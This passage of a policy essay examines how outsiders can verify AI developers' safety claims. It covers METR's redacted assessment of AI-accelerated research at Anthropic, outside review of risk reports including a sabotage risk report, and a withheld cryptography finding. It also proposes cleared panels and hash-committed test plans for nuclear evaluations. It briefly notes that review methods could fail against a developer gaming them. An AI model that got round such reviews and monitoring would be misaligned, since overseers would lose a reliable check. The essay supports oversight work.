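The most detailed recent example involves commercial rather than classified secrets. On 5 November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much faster Anthropic's research had become and how much of the change was due to AI. If a company's models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than regulators expect.

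METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

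METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

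That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

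### What readers gained

In its public August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which the company was less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

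The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's February 2026 policy set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling, meaning a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. But the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already, which nobody could have worked out from the public August report.

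METR also published details that a company would have little reason to volunteer. Its team was not unanimous about the main estimate. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

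Some of the caution disappeared as the finding spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks.

### What readers still could not check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

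METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, since another honest reviewer might have reached a different figure. Readers can see how much the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions, but they cannot check the 80% attributed to AI in the same way, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on that attribution.

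A committee of the British Parliament has asked to see METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a reply on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard for others to verify.

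The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it confidential. Byrne is right, and a second set of readers would be especially useful when the evidence is open to interpretation. The committee would probably need technical advisers to learn much from it.

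Each additional reader also adds some risk of a leak. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. Two months later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

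### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has a regular process for outsiders to review its risk reports. Under the February 2026 policy, it gives the reviewer a private copy, removing only what it legally cannot share or must withhold to protect its legal rights, and asks for a public response within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, then the redactions in the public version, including whether any of them matter to a disagreement. Reviewers must keep the confidential material secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

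The policy requires such a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic believes could double the pace of AI research. If Anthropic judges the speedup to be less than twofold, the review is optional. Anthropic has sought reviews that the policy did not require.

METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic, which makes its agreement more credible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the report's redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, after seeing another unredacted report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly. But in May METR (2026) concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion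 about automated research. One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The same review showed that the rules let a company avoid scrutiny of a redaction by leaving the material out of the report in the first place. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and the survey, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

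This is roughly what has happened to nuclear risk, which the February report does not assess. Anthropic also removed a whole appendix, including its title, from the published version, but a reviewer can at least see that it is missing and ask about it. If Anthropic added nuclear risk back to the report, the reviewer's copy would still omit anything the company cannot legally share, and Anthropic itself has only NNSA's high-level metrics.

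### The December 2026 cryptography statement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

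The US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the discovery. The NCSC confirmed that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. Like the companies, it is keeping the details secret.

The NCSC's confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. A mathematical argument is either valid or not, the agency has access to people who can tell, and other mathematicians would probably expose a false confirmation once they worked on the problem. Other organisations have also acted as if the discovery were real. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, and both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. However, the NCSC learned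 of the discovery from the Americans, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the full argument.

The NCSC's reassurance is weaker evidence. An agency that wanted to prevent panic would play down a serious threat as well as a minor one. The word "immediate" is also vague, and a threat that is years away can still affect messages sent today, because an attacker can record them in encrypted form and decrypt them later. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and may have its own reasons for wanting the details to stay secret.

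The most useful public information about the severity of the findings came from the press. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply.

A similar confirmation of NNSA's work on Claude would be harder to interpret. Whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a bomb is a matter of expert judgement, and outsiders would see nothing like a rush to new standards from which they could infer that NNSA had found something.

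### When a reviewer's word carries weight

A reviewer's verdict is most trustworthy when the reviewer loses nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, has seen the evidence most likely to reveal a problem, controls the wording of the verdict, and is allowed to tell readers what is missing. The table compares METR and the NCSC with the outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

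| | METR on Anthropic | NCSC on cryptography | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment, but depends on companies for access | Independent of both companies; part of an intelligence agency | Hired by the companies they audit |
| Access | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | A briefing from the US government; full extent unknown | Not settled by the announced deadlines |
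| Control over the text | Chose its methods and conclusions; Anthropic could remove evidence | Its own, within secrecy law | Not settled |
| Right to disclose what is missing | Yes, including whether findings depended on it | Decides for itself what to keep secret | Not settled |

METR's independence has limits. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It acknowledged in the November assessment that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

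The Accord is much less specific. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they know what to check against. There is no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings, and a company could comply by paying a firm to write a confidential report for its board.

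In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. None of these four organisations specialises in nuclear weapons.

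Access also depends on whether a company's employees feel free to talk to a reviewer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Its investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a written agreement on who may share what information with a reviewer would protect both the employees and the company.

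### A cleared panel for the nuclear tests

METR could not simply do the same work at NNSA. The reviewers would need clearances, and many of the people who best understand weapons design are employed by the laboratories that NNSA oversees.

Iris Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists offers a partial model. It would have federally funded research centres assess the standards for the NSA's cyber tests. The candidates include MITRE's centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

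These centres have more expertise in software than in warheads. Los Alamos and Livermore are also federally funded research centres and have a great deal of warhead expertise, but NNSA sponsors them. A panel that combined retired weapons scientists with cleared AI testers would be more independent. So would one that included British government scientists, with whom the United States already shares some nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement.

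Such a panel could disclose which models NNSA tested, whether the safeguards were on, whether NNSA had set a threshold beforehand, and whether the developer's decision was consistent with the result. This would answer most of the questions a reader needs to ask about a safety evaluation, without revealing any scores.

An unfavourable verdict is riskier to publish. If the panel wrote that the tests had neglected one of the easier routes to a weapon, it would encourage attackers to look for that route. It could instead say publicly that the tests had a serious gap and describe the gap only in a classified version. But the Energy Department would review the public text for secrets and might also be tempted to remove embarrassing passages, so the panel would need the same right as METR to disclose that officials had removed something and whether the panel's conclusion depended on the removed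 material.

NNSA could also prove to the panel that it had not moved the threshold after seeing the results. Before a test, it would publish a hash of its test plan, a short string of characters computed from the document. If anyone later changed the plan, its hash would no longer match the published one. NNSA would have to add a long random number to the plan before computing the hash, because otherwise an outsider who guessed the rest of the wording could find the threshold by trying every possible value until the hash matched.

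NNSA could also apply Liu's idea of published criteria for trusted partners to the developers that may receive its list of nuclear warning signs. General criteria would reveal almost nothing secret. They would not show how dangerous any model is, but a small developer could use them to find out whether it is eligible for help.

### Unclassified summaries

The government has published summaries of secret nuclear reviews before. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government and hold clearances, reviewed research by Los Alamos and Livermore on the lifetimes of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In the unclassified summary of *Pit Lifetime* (2006), JASON judged that most types have credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that there were clear ways to deal with the others, which it did not name.

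The summary was useful even without the data because it came from people outside the laboratories, addressed a public question, and weakened the case for a large new pit factory that NNSA wanted at the time. JASON was not fully independent, because it relied on government contracts. When the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, NNSA provided funding.

A summary of the AI tests could be equally short. NNSA might publish once a year how many models it had tested, how many had exceeded its threshold, and whether the developers had then strengthened their safeguards. If it reported that two of ten unnamed models were above the threshold, an attacker would learn little, since anyone looking for help would try the most capable models first. But a customer or regulator would not learn whether a particular release was safe. If NNSA had tested only two or three models, outsiders could probably guess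 which ones had exceeded the threshold.

A yearly summary would also run into the problem that the "no comment" policy is meant to avoid. If NNSA reported every year that no model gave significant help with a nuclear weapon, and then left the sentence out one year, everyone would infer that a model had. NNSA would have to commit from the start to publishing the same set of figures every year, whatever the results.

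### Tests built from unclassified material

Physicists without security clearances could write test problems on related subjects, such as shock waves, civilian reactors or the behaviour of metals under pressure, and developers could publish the scores. The problems would have to be very hard, because frontier models already score about 90% on public science tests such as GPQA-Diamond.

If the physicists worked without NNSA's help, their choice of problems would not reveal what the government worries about, but nobody outside would know whether a model that scored well was dangerous. If NNSA chose the problems, the test would be more relevant, but the selection might reveal which skills matter most, and officials might classify it as a compilation.

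NNSA could give the same models both the public test and its secret one, and publish only whether the two tests ranked them in the same order. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so an exact match would be unlikely to happen by chance. If the rankings matched, developers could use the public test for new models with some confidence that it tracked the secret one.

A match would also reveal how the models ranked on the secret test to anyone with the public scores. Outsiders could have guessed much of that ranking from the models' general abilities, but the government would now have confirmed it. They would also learn that models that do better on the public problems tend to do better on the secret ones, which could help a weapons programme choose problems for training its own model.
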